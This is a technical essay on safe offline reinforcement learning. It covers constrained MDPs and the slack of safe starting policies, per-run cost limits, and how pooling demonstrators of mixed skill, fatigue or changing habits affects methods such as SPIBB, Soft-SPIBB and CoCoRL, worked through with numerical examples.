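In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) call a policy strictly safe if its expected cost, J(π), is below the limit, τ. The difference, τ − J(π), is the policy's slack. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, requires a strictly safe policy and its expected cost as inputs. With high probability, every policy the algorithm runs while learning has an expected cost within the limit.

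*Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) points out that without a starting point known to be safe, even the first attempt might break the limit. A policy exactly at the limit isn't enough either, because trying anything new has uncertain effects and could push it over.

A rule for mixing two policies makes this clear. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, analyse an algorithm called S-OPS, which draws lots before each episode between the safe policy and an exploratory one. The winner acts for the whole episode. If the safe policy costs at most β and the exploratory policy might cost as much as w, which is over the limit, the safe policy's chance of winning is

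λ = (w − τ) / (w − β)

Suppose the limit is 1 and w is 1.5. A safe policy that costs 0.7 has to run in 62.5% of episodes, and one that costs 0.9 has to run in 83%. If the safe policy costs exactly 1, λ is 1 and the algorithm never explores.

The rule keeps the expected cost of the lottery within the limit (0.625 × 0.7 + 0.375 × 1.5 = 1), which is usually all that "zero violation" means in this literature. Anyone affected by an exploratory episode may still face an expected cost of 1.5.

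OptPess-LP uses the safe policy as a fallback instead of drawing lots:

1. Estimate the costs and transition probabilities from the episodes so far, and add a penalty to the cost of actions that the algorithm has rarely tried.
2. Calculate the safe policy's cost with these penalties. If it isn't yet below the midpoint between the policy's true cost and the limit, run the safe policy again.
3. Otherwise, take all the policies whose penalised cost is within the limit, and run the one with the highest estimated return, counting a bonus for rarely tried actions.

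For a safe policy that costs 0.7, the midpoint is 0.85. The penalties shrink as data accumulate, so the algorithm eventually starts to explore, but it may take a long time. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, found that OptPess-LP kept choosing the safe policy for long stretches. Their own algorithm runs the safe policy for a fixed initial period and then explores more boldly. The length of that period is proportional to

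|S|² |A| H⁴ / slack²

where H is the number of steps in an episode. One of their test problems has only three states, two actions and six steps, with a limit of 3 and a safe policy that costs 0.6. The expression still comes to about 4,000 episodes, before constants and logarithms.

Slack also affects regret, the total shortfall in performance over all episodes compared with always running the best safe policy. The table shows how the regret bounds for four algorithms depend on the number of episodes T, the slack d of the starting policy, and the largest slack ρ that any policy could have. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the size of the problem, and applies when d is below 1. DOPE+, from *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), refines DOPE.

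| Algorithm | Part that grows with the number of episodes | Fixed part |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | √T / d | 1 / d² |
| DOPE+ | √T / d | 1 / d² |
| S-OPS | √T / d | 1 / d |
| MA-OPS | √T / ρ | 1 / (dρ) |

Zuo and Stradi introduce MA-OPS, which first looks for a better starting policy. It mixes each candidate with the original policy to keep the search within the limit, and stops when it finds a policy with at least half the largest possible slack. With d at 0.1 and ρ at 0.7, the growing part of the bound would be seven times smaller than for S-OPS, ignoring constants. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that stays within the limit in every episode can improve on the last row, except by logarithmic factors. A pooled policy with little slack is therefore a usable start, but some loss from searching for a better one is unavoidable.

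These are worst-case bounds, and in practice regret depends on more than slack. When Bura and colleagues tried several safe policies, the less cautious ones led to slightly lower regret even though they had less slack, probably because they performed better while the algorithm was still relying on them.

### What the pool costs

Expected cost, like expected return, is a sum over steps, so an exact pooled policy has the demonstrators' average cost under the same conditions that give it their average return. Suppose three robot operators average 0.2, 0.4 and 1.5 bumps per run, and the limit is 1. If they supply equal numbers of runs, the pooled policy has an expected cost of 0.7 bumps per run. It is strictly safe, with a slack of 0.3, although one operator is well over the limit.

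The result depends on how many runs each operator logged. In this table, the first two operators split the remaining runs equally.

| Third operator's share of runs | Cost of the pooled policy | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| One third | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 1.02 | None |

When the third operator's share reaches 60%, the pooled policy exceeds the limit and none of the four algorithms can start from it, even though no operator's behaviour has changed. The policy crosses the limit at a share of about 58%, but exploration slows well before that. Raising the share from a third to a half cuts the slack by two thirds and makes DOPE's initial period nine times as long.

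Leaving out the third operator's runs would more than double the original slack, but the analyst can do this only if the logs record who acted. Leaving them out could also be unsafe if the third operator had the most awkward tasks, because the other two haven't shown that they would stay within the limit on those tasks.

An average of 0.7 can also hide dangerous behaviour in particular states. If only the third operator let the arm get close to a wall, the pooled policy imitates only that operator there. The average stays low because the policy rarely goes near the wall, but an exploring algorithm may do so more often.

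The analyst also needs a reliable estimate of the starting policy's cost, though Zuo and Stradi require only an upper bound. If 200 independent runs average 0.7 bumps with a standard deviation of 1, the 95% upper bound on the average cost is about 0.82, which reduces the usable slack from 0.3 to 0.18.

That bound describes the people, but the robot would run a policy estimated from their logs. The clone of the Ms. Pac-Man players scored half as much as they did, and a clone of the operators could bump into things more often than they do. Liu and colleagues describe how to estimate an unknown cost by running the starting policy repeatedly until it is clear how far its cost falls below the limit. But this requires the starting policy to be safe, and a clone may not be. Testing the clone in a simulator or under close supervision could help.

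If the pooled policy exceeds the limit, exploration can still proceed with a weaker guarantee. Liu and colleagues give a second algorithm for cases where a strictly safe policy exists but is unknown. Its total violation stays below a fixed amount, however long it runs. Their measure lets episodes below the limit offset episodes above it, so violations in the early episodes may add up to more than this total.

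### A limit on every run

Suppose a delivery route has two risky shortcuts. Driver A always takes only the first, and driver B always takes only the second. Each shortcut adds 1 point of risk, and no run may exceed 1 point, so both drivers always stay within the limit.

If the drivers make the same number of runs and the state records only the van's position, the pooled policy takes each shortcut with probability one half.

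| Cost of a run | Drivers' runs | Pooled policy's runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 25% |

The average cost is 1 in both columns, but the pooled policy breaks the limit in a quarter of its runs. Adding drivers hardly changes that fraction. With ten drivers who each take a different one of ten shortcuts, the pooled policy takes two or more shortcuts in 26% of runs, and it could occasionally take several.

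Keeping the average cost below the limit doesn't prevent individual runs from exceeding it. If the limit were 1.5, the pooled policy's average would be 0.5 below it, but a quarter of its runs would still have a cost of 2. Making the policy more cautious doesn't solve the problem either, unless it gives up one of the shortcuts altogether. Halving the probability of taking each shortcut would still leave one run in 16 over the original limit, and the van would usually take no shortcut at all.

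McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study limits that the accumulated cost must never exceed at any point in any run. They note that a car can't run on fuel it has only on average. They prove that policies designed to meet a limit on expected cost can exceed such a limit by an arbitrarily large amount. They also show that a policy that doesn't track the cost so far may have to be far too cautious, even in a problem with one state, two actions and two steps.

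They fix this by adding the accumulated cost to the state. When the van reaches the second shortcut, its state then includes whether it has already incurred a cost of 1. In the logs, drivers with a cost of 1 never took the second shortcut, and drivers with a cost of 0 always did. The probabilities of taking it, estimated from these counts, are therefore 0 and 1, so every run of the pooled policy has a total cost of exactly 1.

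The repair works more generally because it makes going over the limit a separate state, which the demonstrators never visit. By the occupancy theorem of Laroche and colleagues, the exact pooled policy visits every state as often as they do, so it never goes over the limit either.

An estimated policy isn't quite as reliable, because dividing the states by accumulated cost leaves less data for each, and the logs may be missing some combinations of state and cost that the people could have reached. In a state that never appears in the logs, the counting formula gives all actions equal probability, including those that would break the limit. An analyst could rule those out by following McMahan and Zhu, who allow an action only if every cost it could produce fits within the remaining budget. This requires knowing the possible costs reliably, and an action that fits the budget now may still leave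 no action that fits later.

Whole bumps or shortcuts are easy to track, but quantities with many decimal places can produce an enormous number of states. McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy is then as hard as the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. They offer approximations that allow small overruns.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives a neural network the remaining budget as an additional input and adds a penalty once the budget is used up. This works with many standard learning algorithms, and a policy trained for one budget can often handle others. An infinite penalty would rule out exceeding the budget, but in practice they use a large finite one, so the guarantee is only approximate. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) also adds the remaining budget to the state when learning from fixed logs.

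An algorithm can also monitor the cost of a run and hand control to a safe policy partway through. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, which does this with a cautious policy learned from old data or a simulator. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come if it takes that action and then switches to the cautious policy. If the cost so far is 0.5 and the forecast is 0.6, the total exceeds a limit of 1, so the cautious policy takes over immediately.

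Despite this monitoring, Wendl and colleagues guarantee only that the expected cost stays within the limit. They also assume that the cautious policy is safe under every environment model they consider plausible at the start. A pooled human policy may not be, particularly if it has to take over in situations that the demonstrators avoided and therefore never logged.

### Safe sets from several people

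If every demonstrator is safe on average, so is any mixture of them. The mixture's expected cost is Σ wᵢ J(πᵢ), and a weighted average of numbers no larger than τ can't exceed τ. But a mixture can be safe on average even when some of its demonstrators aren't, as the three operators show.

A pooled policy can be a better starting point than any one demonstrator's policy. Suppose a robot must average at most 1 bump and at most 1 dropped object per run. One operator averages 0.9 bumps and 0.1 drops, and another averages 0.1 bumps and 0.9 drops. Slack is the smallest gap between an average and its limit, so each operator has a slack of 0.1. If both operators contribute the same number of runs, the pooled policy averages 0.5 bumps and 0.5 drops, so its slack is 0.5.

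This result covers mixtures of people and the pooled policy that matches them, but not the equal-weight average of their action probabilities. Suppose one driver takes an icy road in 10% of runs and always speeds on it, while another always takes it and never speeds. If speeding on ice has a cost of 5, the drivers' average costs are 0.5 and 0, both within a limit of 1. The pooled policy has an average cost of 0.25. The equal-weight average takes the icy road 55% of the time and speeds on it half the time, so its average cost is 1.375, which exceeds the limit even though both drivers stay within it.

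Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, use the safety of mixtures to work out what is allowed when nobody has written the limits down. Their demonstrators may want different things, such as turning left or right at a junction, but all respect the same unknown limits. The method, CoCoRL, has three steps:

1. Summarise each demonstrator by the expected discounted totals of certain features, such as speed or closeness to other cars. The unknown costs must be weighted sums of these features.
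2. Take all the weighted averages of these summaries. They form a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains every demonstrator.
3. For a new goal, find the best policy whose summary lies inside the hull.

Every policy in the hull is safe on average. Lindner and colleagues also prove that the hull is the largest set anyone can guarantee to be safe without further assumptions, because any policy outside it would break some possible set of limits that the demonstrators all respect.

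In tests on computer-generated demonstrations, CoCoRL always returned safe policies in small grid worlds, while methods that tried to infer a reward from the demonstrations didn't. In a driving simulator, it learned from left and right turns and then had to drive straight on. It stayed safe, but it needed around 200 demonstrations to perform well. When the search found no policy inside the hull, the car used a default controller that stopped before the junction.

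Each real demonstrator would also have to supply many runs, because the summaries are estimates. With 20 people, 10 features, three limits and a discount factor of 0.9, the theorem requires about 35,000 runs per person to keep any overrun below 0.1 with 95% confidence.

The method also depends on knowing which runs belong to which person. If an analyst pools everyone's runs first, the hull shrinks to a single point and leaves almost nothing to choose from. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem in another method, where too little variety leads to constraints that forbid everything the expert didn't do. Differences between people make a pooled policy hard to interpret, but they are useful for this method.

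CoCoRL's main weakness is that it treats every demonstrator as safe. With the three operators, the hull would include the third operator's own policy, at 1.5 bumps per run. This is more dangerous than using the pooled policy, which stays near the middle of the hull. If the new reward is a weighted sum of the same features, at least one best policy lies at a corner of the hull, and each corner is one demonstrator's policy. A single reckless demonstrator who scores well on the new goal could therefore determine the whole policy.

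In *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) also keep experts separate, but use them to narrow down an unknown reward. They retain every reward under which each expert is close to optimal, then choose the policy with the highest worst-case value across those rewards. In their example, an expert takes a route worth 100 points under one possible reward and 70 under another. A different route is worth 90 under both, so the method ranks it above the expert's. This works only if all the experts are nearly optimal under some common reward. If they disagree by more than the permitted tolerance, no such reward exists.

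## What happens when novice mistakes count as normal behaviour?

A pooled policy can take any action that a demonstrator took in the current state, including mistakes that only novices make. The actions it takes with non-zero probability in a state are its action support. If experts always respond to a situation one way and novices sometimes respond another way, the experts' support contains one action and the pool's contains two. Most offline methods keep the new policy close to the logged behaviour, but they define "close" differently, so one method may have to repeat a mistake that another rules out.

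Suppose a robot arm is holding a nut slightly off-centre above a rod. The operator can realign the nut, which succeeds 80% of the time, or push down harder, which succeeds 50% of the time. Experts always realign, but novices push 30% of the time. If experts and novices each account for half of the visits to this state, the pooled policy pushes 15% of the time.

### Mistakes that SPIBB has to copy

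SPIBB copies the reference policy's probability for any action with fewer examples than its threshold. Simão and colleagues used a threshold of 7 in their random problems. If the logs contain 20 visits to the state with the off-centre nut, and demonstrators pushed in 3 of them, SPIBB has to push with probability 0.15, even if all three pushes failed.

If a job involves ten such nuts, the new policy pushes 1.5 times per job on average, as the people did, but it spreads the pushes over more jobs. Experts' jobs contain no pushes and 97% of novices' jobs contain at least one, so about half of the logged jobs contain at least one. Under the new policy, 80% of jobs do.

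With 60 visits and 9 pushes, the pooled probability is still 0.15, but SPIBB now treats the value of pushing as known. It gives all the probability to whichever action has the higher estimated value, so it usually stops pushing. But the estimate for pushing comes from nine novice attempts. If the estimate for realigning is accurate, pushing looks better when at least eight of those attempts succeeded. This happens about 2% of the time, and the new policy then pushes on every visit. Across 50 states like this one, we would expect about one such error.

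Scholl and colleagues tested SPIBB on a task in which a boat has to stay close to a waterfall without going over. A threshold of 7 visits performed best. As on the 25-square grid, SPIBB's formal guarantee does not rule out any outcome at such a low threshold. Guaranteeing a margin of 8 points, on returns of at most 80, would have required a threshold of about 1.8 million visits.

### What the guarantee still promises

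SPIBB can copy the novices' mistake and still meet its guarantee relative to the pooled policy. In the state with 20 visits, both policies succeed 75.5% of the time. A manager who hears that a new policy is "no worse than current practice" may picture a competent operator, who would succeed 80% of the time, but SPIBB doesn't guarantee that rate. A customer now faces a 15% chance of a push, up from none if an expert would have fitted the nut and down from 30% if a novice would have.

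The policy may also recover badly from a mistake. If a hard push jams the nut in a way that experts never encounter, every logged decision in the jammed state comes from a novice. The pooled policy in that state is therefore purely novice behaviour, and SPIBB copies it wherever the counts are low.

An analyst who knows which decisions came from experts can estimate the reference from those alone, which gives pushing a probability of zero. In the state with 20 visits, SPIBB copies that probability and never pushes. In the state with 60 visits, the result depends on whose actions the analyst counts toward the threshold. If novices' actions count, there are nine examples of pushing, and SPIBB may still switch to it after a run of lucky outcomes. If only experts' actions count, there are no examples, and the probability of pushing stays at zero.

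SPIBB's proof also no longer applies when an expert reference is combined with everyone's logs, because the proof requires the logs to come from the reference. Laroche and colleagues treat a well-documented action, and whatever the reference does after it until the next free choice, as one long step. Novices' logs don't match those steps.

### Letting rare actions change a little

The SPIBB variant that can lower the probability of a rare action, but never raise it, suits novice mistakes well. In the state with 20 visits, it stops pushing unless all three pushes worked, because only then does pushing look better than realigning. That happens 12.5% of the time, and the probability of pushing then stays at 0.15. The average probability of pushing therefore falls from 0.15 to about 0.02. An algorithm with no constraint would always push when all three pushes had worked, for an average of 0.125.

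But the variant can also remove a rare action that was right. If pushing were the better action, with the success rates reversed, there would still be about a 10% chance that at least two of the three pushes failed, and the variant would then stop pushing. People may also take unusual actions for good reasons that the logs don't show.

The variant works best when rare actions tend to be bad. When Laroche and colleagues generated the data with random moves, standard SPIBB did slightly better than the variant. They explain that the variant normally benefits because the people or programs producing the logs tend to choose better-than-average actions. In a mixed group of demonstrators, that tendency should hold where experts make most decisions, but it may fail in states that mainly novices reach.

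Soft-SPIBB, from Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaces the threshold with a budget for each state:

Σₐ e(s, a) × |π(a | s) − π̂(a | s)| ≤ ε

where

e(s, a) = √[ 2 ln(2|S||A| / δ) / N(s, a) ]

Here π̂ is the reference, ε is the budget, and e is the amount of budget used per unit of change in an action's probability. Suppose a problem has 50 states and four actions, with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.5. In the state with 20 visits, e is 2.45 for pushing and 1.03 for realigning. Moving probability from one to the other uses 3.48 per unit, so the algorithm can move at most 0.144. It can almost eliminate pushing, but if the three pushes happened to work, it can instead nearly double the probability of a push, to 0.29.

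With 60 visits, Soft-SPIBB can lower the probability of pushing to 0 or raise it to 0.40, whereas standard SPIBB can raise it to 1. Soft-SPIBB's budget therefore limits the damage from nine lucky outcomes but doesn't prevent it.

Scholl and colleagues found that Soft-SPIBB's original safety proof wrongly assumes that uncertainty can't grow much from one step to the next. That assumption fails when one action leads to many different states, as a mistake often might. Suppose nine pushes jam the nut in nine different ways. The logs contain nine examples of the push but only one of each jam, so the error measure is three times as large after the push as before it. With a discount factor of 0.95, the assumption allows it to grow by only about 5%.

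They also tried a version that counts only increases in probability, so removing a suspicious action counts only through the probability it adds to other actions. This version has no safety proof either, but it performed best of the SPIBB methods on both test problems.

### Keeping only common actions

Batch-constrained methods restrict the action support directly. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, allow an action only if

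π̂(a | s) / maxₐ′ π̂(a′ | s) > τ

and then take the allowed action with the highest estimated value. They set τ at 0.3. In the nut example, pushing has a relative probability of 0.15 / 0.85, or about 0.18, so the method excludes it. The number of visits makes no difference.

This rule measures how common an action is, not how good it is. Suppose experts have two equally good ways to realign the nut and use them equally often. Each then has a pooled probability of 0.425, and pushing has a relative probability of 0.35, so the novices' mistake passes because the experts are split between two methods. In a state that mainly novices reach, 80% of the logged actions might be mistakes and 20% correct. The correct action would then have a relative probability of 0.25, and the method would discard it.

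The rule is much better at removing scattered errors than shared ones. Fujimoto and colleagues generated their logs with a partly trained program that acted at random in roughly 16% of steps, about as often as the pool makes mistakes in the nut example. On most of the nine Atari games they tested, the batch-constrained method matched the program's performance without the random actions. In a game with 18 possible actions, random errors at that rate give each wrong action a probability of less than 1%. But novices who all misunderstand a task in the same way make the same wrong action more common, so the rule is less likely to remove it.

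For continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, the method can't list every action and compare probabilities. Mandlekar and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which is to draw several candidate actions from a model of the logged behaviour and take the one with the highest estimated value. If a mistake has probability 0.15, ten candidates will include it about 80% of the time, so the algorithm relies on its value estimates to reject it. *Expert Behavior Prior Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the best of several such candidates to guide learning, but its algorithm gathers its own data in simulation and involves no human demonstrators.

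The table shows the probabilities of pushing that each method could choose. The second-to-last row uses the reroute constraint, which limits changes to a ratio of the pooled probability.

| Method | 3 pushes in 20 visits | 9 pushes in 60 visits |
|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, pooled reference | 0.15 | 0 or 1 |
| SPIBB, expert reference, everyone's counts | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| SPIBB, expert reference, experts' counts | 0 | 0 |
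| SPIBB variant that only lowers rare actions | 0 or 0.15 | 0 or 1 |
| Soft-SPIBB, budget 0.5 | 0.006 to 0.29 | 0 to 0.40 |
| Soft-SPIBB charging only for increases, budget 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.33 |
| Reroute, limits 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.075 to 0.225 | 0.075 to 0.225 |
| Batch-constrained, threshold 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

### What mistakes can teach

Removing novices from the data would prevent all of these problems, but it could also leave nothing to learn from. If every expert realigns the nut every time, the logs contain the result of only one action, and SPIBB can only return the experts' policy. Scholl and colleagues ran into this difficulty with the boat. Their first policy always took the same action in a given state, so they made it act at random 10% of the time to produce useful data.

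Experts can also share a bad habit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if the logged behaviour never includes the best action in a state, a batch-constrained method can't discover it, however much data it has. A novice who doesn't know the usual approach may be the only demonstrator to try a better action.

In a deterministic world, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, extra actions in the logs can't hurt an ideal learner. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) proves that, in such a world, a simple batch-constrained algorithm finds the best policy that uses only logged state-action pairs, provided the logs continue from every state they reach. One failed push would show that pushing fails. The danger in the nut example comes from chance, which can make a bad action look good.

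The best-known argument for using imperfect data comes from Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*. They compared cloning with offline reinforcement learning, which also uses the rewards. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their upper bounds on the shortfall from the best policy are:

- (C − 1)H + |S|H / N for cloning
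- √(C|S|H / N) + C|S|H / N for offline learning

N is the number of logged steps, H is the effective length of the task, and C measures how poorly the logs cover the best policy's behaviour, where C = 1 means perfect coverage. More data shrinks both parts of the bound for offline learning, but not (C − 1)H. A policy cloned from a mixed group keeps making the group's mistakes even with unlimited data, while offline learning can eventually identify which actions were mistakes.

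Kumar and colleagues also argue that imperfect data can be better than the same amount of expert data. A policy trained only on experts may drift into a situation that no expert encountered, and its data won't show how to recover. Logs that include errors and recoveries show how, but they must also contain enough examples of what the best policy would do. If they do, their bound for offline learning on long tasks grows with the square root of the task's length, while the bound for cloning experts grows in proportion to the length.

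The tests used simulated robot tasks with several stages and equal amounts of expert and noisy data. The offline method, CQL, learns deliberately cautious value estimates.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Open and grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |

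Most of the improvement came from the noisy data, not from switching to CQL. Scripted programs generated that data, which included their failed attempts, so the errors may have been more varied than those of human novices. CQL also needed careful tuning. Without it, CQL did worse than cloning on two of the three tasks when both used expert data. On four other tasks with human expert demonstrations, tuned CQL scored 7 points higher than cloning on one, 1 point higher on another, and 7 points lower on a third. Neither method ever succeeded on the fourth.

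More recent results with human operators of mixed skill are less dramatic. In Guo and colleagues' 2026 comparison, 100 demonstrations of the nut task from robomimic's two inexperienced operators were about as useful as 65 from the two experienced ones. But the inexperienced operators were mainly slow, so their demonstrations probably contained few clear examples of what causes failure. The comparison measures how useful the novices were as models to imitate, and provides much less evidence about how useful their mistakes would be to an algorithm that learns from rewards.

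### Learning from novices without copying them

An analyst can use everyone's logs to estimate the effects of actions and only the experts' logs to define the baseline policy. A nut responds to a given push in the same way whoever makes it, so novices' pushes are valid evidence of how it responds, though not of how a competent operator would act.

To separate the two uses, the logs must at least show which trajectories came from experts. They must also describe actions precisely enough to distinguish an expert's gentle nudge from a novice's shove. If the logs record both as "push", nine novice failures are weak evidence of what would happen if an expert pushed. The same problem could arise in a hospital if the log records that a doctor gave a drug but not how quickly.

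Estimating an expert-only reference also requires enough expert data, particularly in states that experts rarely reach. If there are four actions and no expert decisions about a jammed nut, the counting formula would make the reference push it with probability 0.25, more often than the pooled policy pushes an off-centre nut. An analyst could use the pooled policy in those states, or hand control to a person, but would have to state the exception when describing the reference.

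The learning method must also allow the baseline to be estimated from experts alone while the data come from everyone. SPIBB's proof doesn't allow this, but ARMOR accepts any reference policy, so it can use everyone's logs to narrow down how the environment works and still guarantee performance no worse than that of the estimated expert policy.

If the logs don't record which demonstrators were experts, the analyst might keep only the trajectories with the highest returns. Kumar and colleagues discuss this approach for cloning and note that it can remove poor behaviour but leaves less data. It is also a flawed way to define a reference, because it selects for luck and easy cases as well as skill. The filter would keep a novice's push that happened to work and discard an expert's careful realignment that happened to fail.

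## What if a demonstrator learns, tires or drifts while the data are collected?

Novices improve and experts get tired during data collection. Suppose one operator's success rate rises evenly from 40% to 80% during recording. The pooled policy weights early and late attempts equally, so the baseline has a 60% success rate. With enough data, a method could certify a new policy that succeeds 65% of the time as an improvement, even though it is 15 percentage points worse than the operator at the end of recording.

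If the operator had picked up bad habits and fallen from 80% to 40%, the reference would again be 60%. An analyst would reject a policy that scores 55%, although it would be 15 points better than the operator is now.

Fatigue can produce the same average in a third way. Suppose the operator starts every session at 80% and falls steadily to 40% by the end. The 60% average then fairly describes a whole session, both last month and next month, and a policy that averages 65% really would improve on it. The policy would still do worse than the operator for the first three eighths of each session. If it took over only after that point, the two together would average about 68%, better than either alone.

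Only the order of the trajectories tells these three cases apart.

### Which changes can the state represent?

An operator who realigns the nut in 70% of cases and pushes in the other 30%, with no pattern over time, follows a state-based policy. The other kinds of change fit such a policy only if the state includes additional information.

| Kind of change | What to add to the state | Will the logged values come up again? |
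|---|---|---|
| Random inconsistency | Nothing | Yes |
| Practice | Number of earlier attempts | Only for new recruits |
| Fatigue | Time since the session began | Yes, in every session |
| New habit or rule | The date, or the rule in force | Only the latest |

The last column matters as much as the middle one. Adding the number of earlier attempts as an input describes the operator's past behavior well, but only the last few attempts resemble the next one. A ward with steady turnover is an exception, since some of its staff are always new. A rule change causes a similar problem. If a new guideline raises the use of a drug in some state from 10% to 50% halfway through the logs, the pooled probability is 30%, a rate nobody used before or after the change.

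Fatigue is easier to represent because it recurs, but representing it takes more data. Adding the hour of an eight-hour shift to the state gives eight times as many states, which makes the additional margin for an estimated reference about 2.8 times as large. Where data are scarce, SPIBB would also copy the tired operator's habits in the eighth hour, although a robot doesn't get tired. An analyst could avoid this by estimating the reference from the early hours only, but would then be promising to match a rested operator.

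The effect of fatigue also depends on whether it changes which actions people choose or how well they carry them out. If tired operators push more often, but a push works equally well whoever makes it, the pooled policy still earns the operators' average return. But if operators always realign the nut, and succeed 80% of the time when fresh and 60% when tired, the same action has two success rates, so the state omits something that affects the outcome. With equal numbers of fresh and tired attempts, the estimated success rate is 70%, which is probably too low for a robot that repeats the fresh operator's movements.

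A group's behaviour can also drift when no individual changes. Van Parys, for example, attributed the lower spending of experienced emergency doctors to high spenders leaving or moving. An analyst should therefore check who was working at each point before concluding that anyone learned.

### What the theory covers

Laroche and colleagues let a demonstrator remember anything within a trajectory, but assume the memory resets before the next one. They treat each trajectory as the work of a different person because a learner's memory doesn't reset. A single state-based policy can then match the average return over the logs, which is 60% for the improving operator.

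That covers the past average, but it doesn't give a policy that represents the learner. Laroche and colleagues stress that the learner's own occupancy measure is undetermined, because it differs from one trajectory to the next and depends on what happened earlier.

Suppose an operator's old grip succeeds 50% of the time and a new grip succeeds 80% of the time. The operator tries the new grip on the first of 1,000 trajectories, then uses it for the rest if it works and goes back to the old grip if it fails. There is an 80% chance that the success rate in the logs will be about 80%, and a 20% chance that it will be about 50%. The average over many such operators would be 74%, but no single operator's long set of logs would have that rate.

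Now suppose a supervisor tells the operator to use the new grip for 800 trajectories and then the old one for 200. The expected success rate is again 74%, but this time about 95% of such logs will have a success rate within 3 points of that.

The difference between the two operators affects the proof that Simão and colleagues give for an estimated reference. They assume that the trajectories are independent draws from one distribution. Replacing one trajectory with another can then change the share of discounted visits to any group of state-action pairs by at most 1/N. An inequality due to McDiarmid turns this into a bound on how far the logs stray from the expected visits:

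Pr[ (1 − γ) × D ≥ ε ] ≤ (2^(|S||A|) − 2) × e^(−Nε²/2)

Here D is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the differences between the discounted visits in the logs and the expected ones.

McDiarmid's inequality requires the trajectories to be independent, but not identically distributed. It therefore still applies if the demonstrator changes on a fixed schedule, as long as "expected" means the average over the whole schedule. The argument fails if the demonstrator responds to earlier outcomes, because a different result in the first trajectory could change all the later ones.

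Azuma's inequality gives a similar bound even when each trajectory depends on earlier ones, but the bound is around the average of the policies the demonstrator actually followed during data collection. An analyst can therefore still estimate what the demonstrator did on average, but not what the demonstrator would have done if the early trajectories had gone differently.

### When people drop what didn't work

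Learning from outcomes also biases estimates of how well the actions work. If the first attempt with the new grip fails, the logs contain only that failure. If it succeeds, they contain 1,000 attempts with a success rate of about 80%. Averaged over both cases, the estimated success rate is about 64%, 16 points below the true rate. The estimate is too low because the demonstrator abandons the grip after an early failure, so there are no further attempts to correct it.

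SPIBB handles the unlucky case fairly well. One attempt is below any sensible threshold, so SPIBB gives the new grip the operator's probability of 1 in 1,000. The policy stays at about 50% and misses a better grip, but does no worse than the reference. An algorithm that used every estimate, however few the attempts behind it, would give the new grip a success rate of zero.

A milder form of the same bias appears in trials whose design changes as results come in. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, simulated a trial of two equally good options. Each option had an even chance of selection in the first half. In the second half, whichever had the better average so far had a 90% chance. Each option's final average was biased downward, for the same reason as with the grips, but only by about 0.03 standard deviations of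 a single outcome in a trial of 100.

Dividing each result by the probability of selecting that option removes the bias. But the estimates then vary much more after an unlucky start than after a lucky one, and ordinary confidence intervals can be inaccurate. Hadad and colleagues reduce the noise by adding a prediction of each outcome. They also add a second set of weights to keep results with a low selection probability from dominating. With suitable weights, ordinary intervals become accurate as the trial grows. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) extends the approach to trials in which the choice also depends on the individual's characteristics, as it would on a ward.

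These methods suit software better than people because they require known selection probabilities. They also need every option to keep appearing, and people often give up on an option after one bad experience. Hadad and colleagues point out that if a procedure tries an option only a limited number of times, collecting more data will never reveal that option's value.

### How much do people change?

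Practice can make demonstrators much faster. The six robot operators in the Maniformer team's study roughly doubled or more than doubled their hourly output within weeks. An operator who speeds up records more trajectories per hour later on, so the pooled policy is weighted towards recent behaviour, though data from the early weeks still influence it.

The evidence on fatigue is much less consistent, partly because tiredness is hard to measure. Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan (2023), in *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue*, tried to infer it from doctors' notes. Their data covered 129,228 visits to one emergency department, where 60 doctors worked 11,592 shifts. They trained a model to distinguish notes by doctors who had worked at least five of the previous seven days from notes by doctors on their first shift in a week. Given one note of each kind, the model would identify the busier doctor's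 note about 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It also gave higher fatigue scores to notes from overnight shifts and notes written after a doctor had seen many patients, although it hadn't trained on either.

Tests for heart attack were 17.9% less likely to find one when the score was one standard deviation higher, which suggests that doctors were worse at choosing which patients to test. The published version, *A machine learning model using clinical notes to identify physician fatigue* (2025), reports 19%. The number of days worked had no detectable effect on this outcome. If the score does measure fatigue, adding a work schedule to the state would miss most of fatigue's effect.

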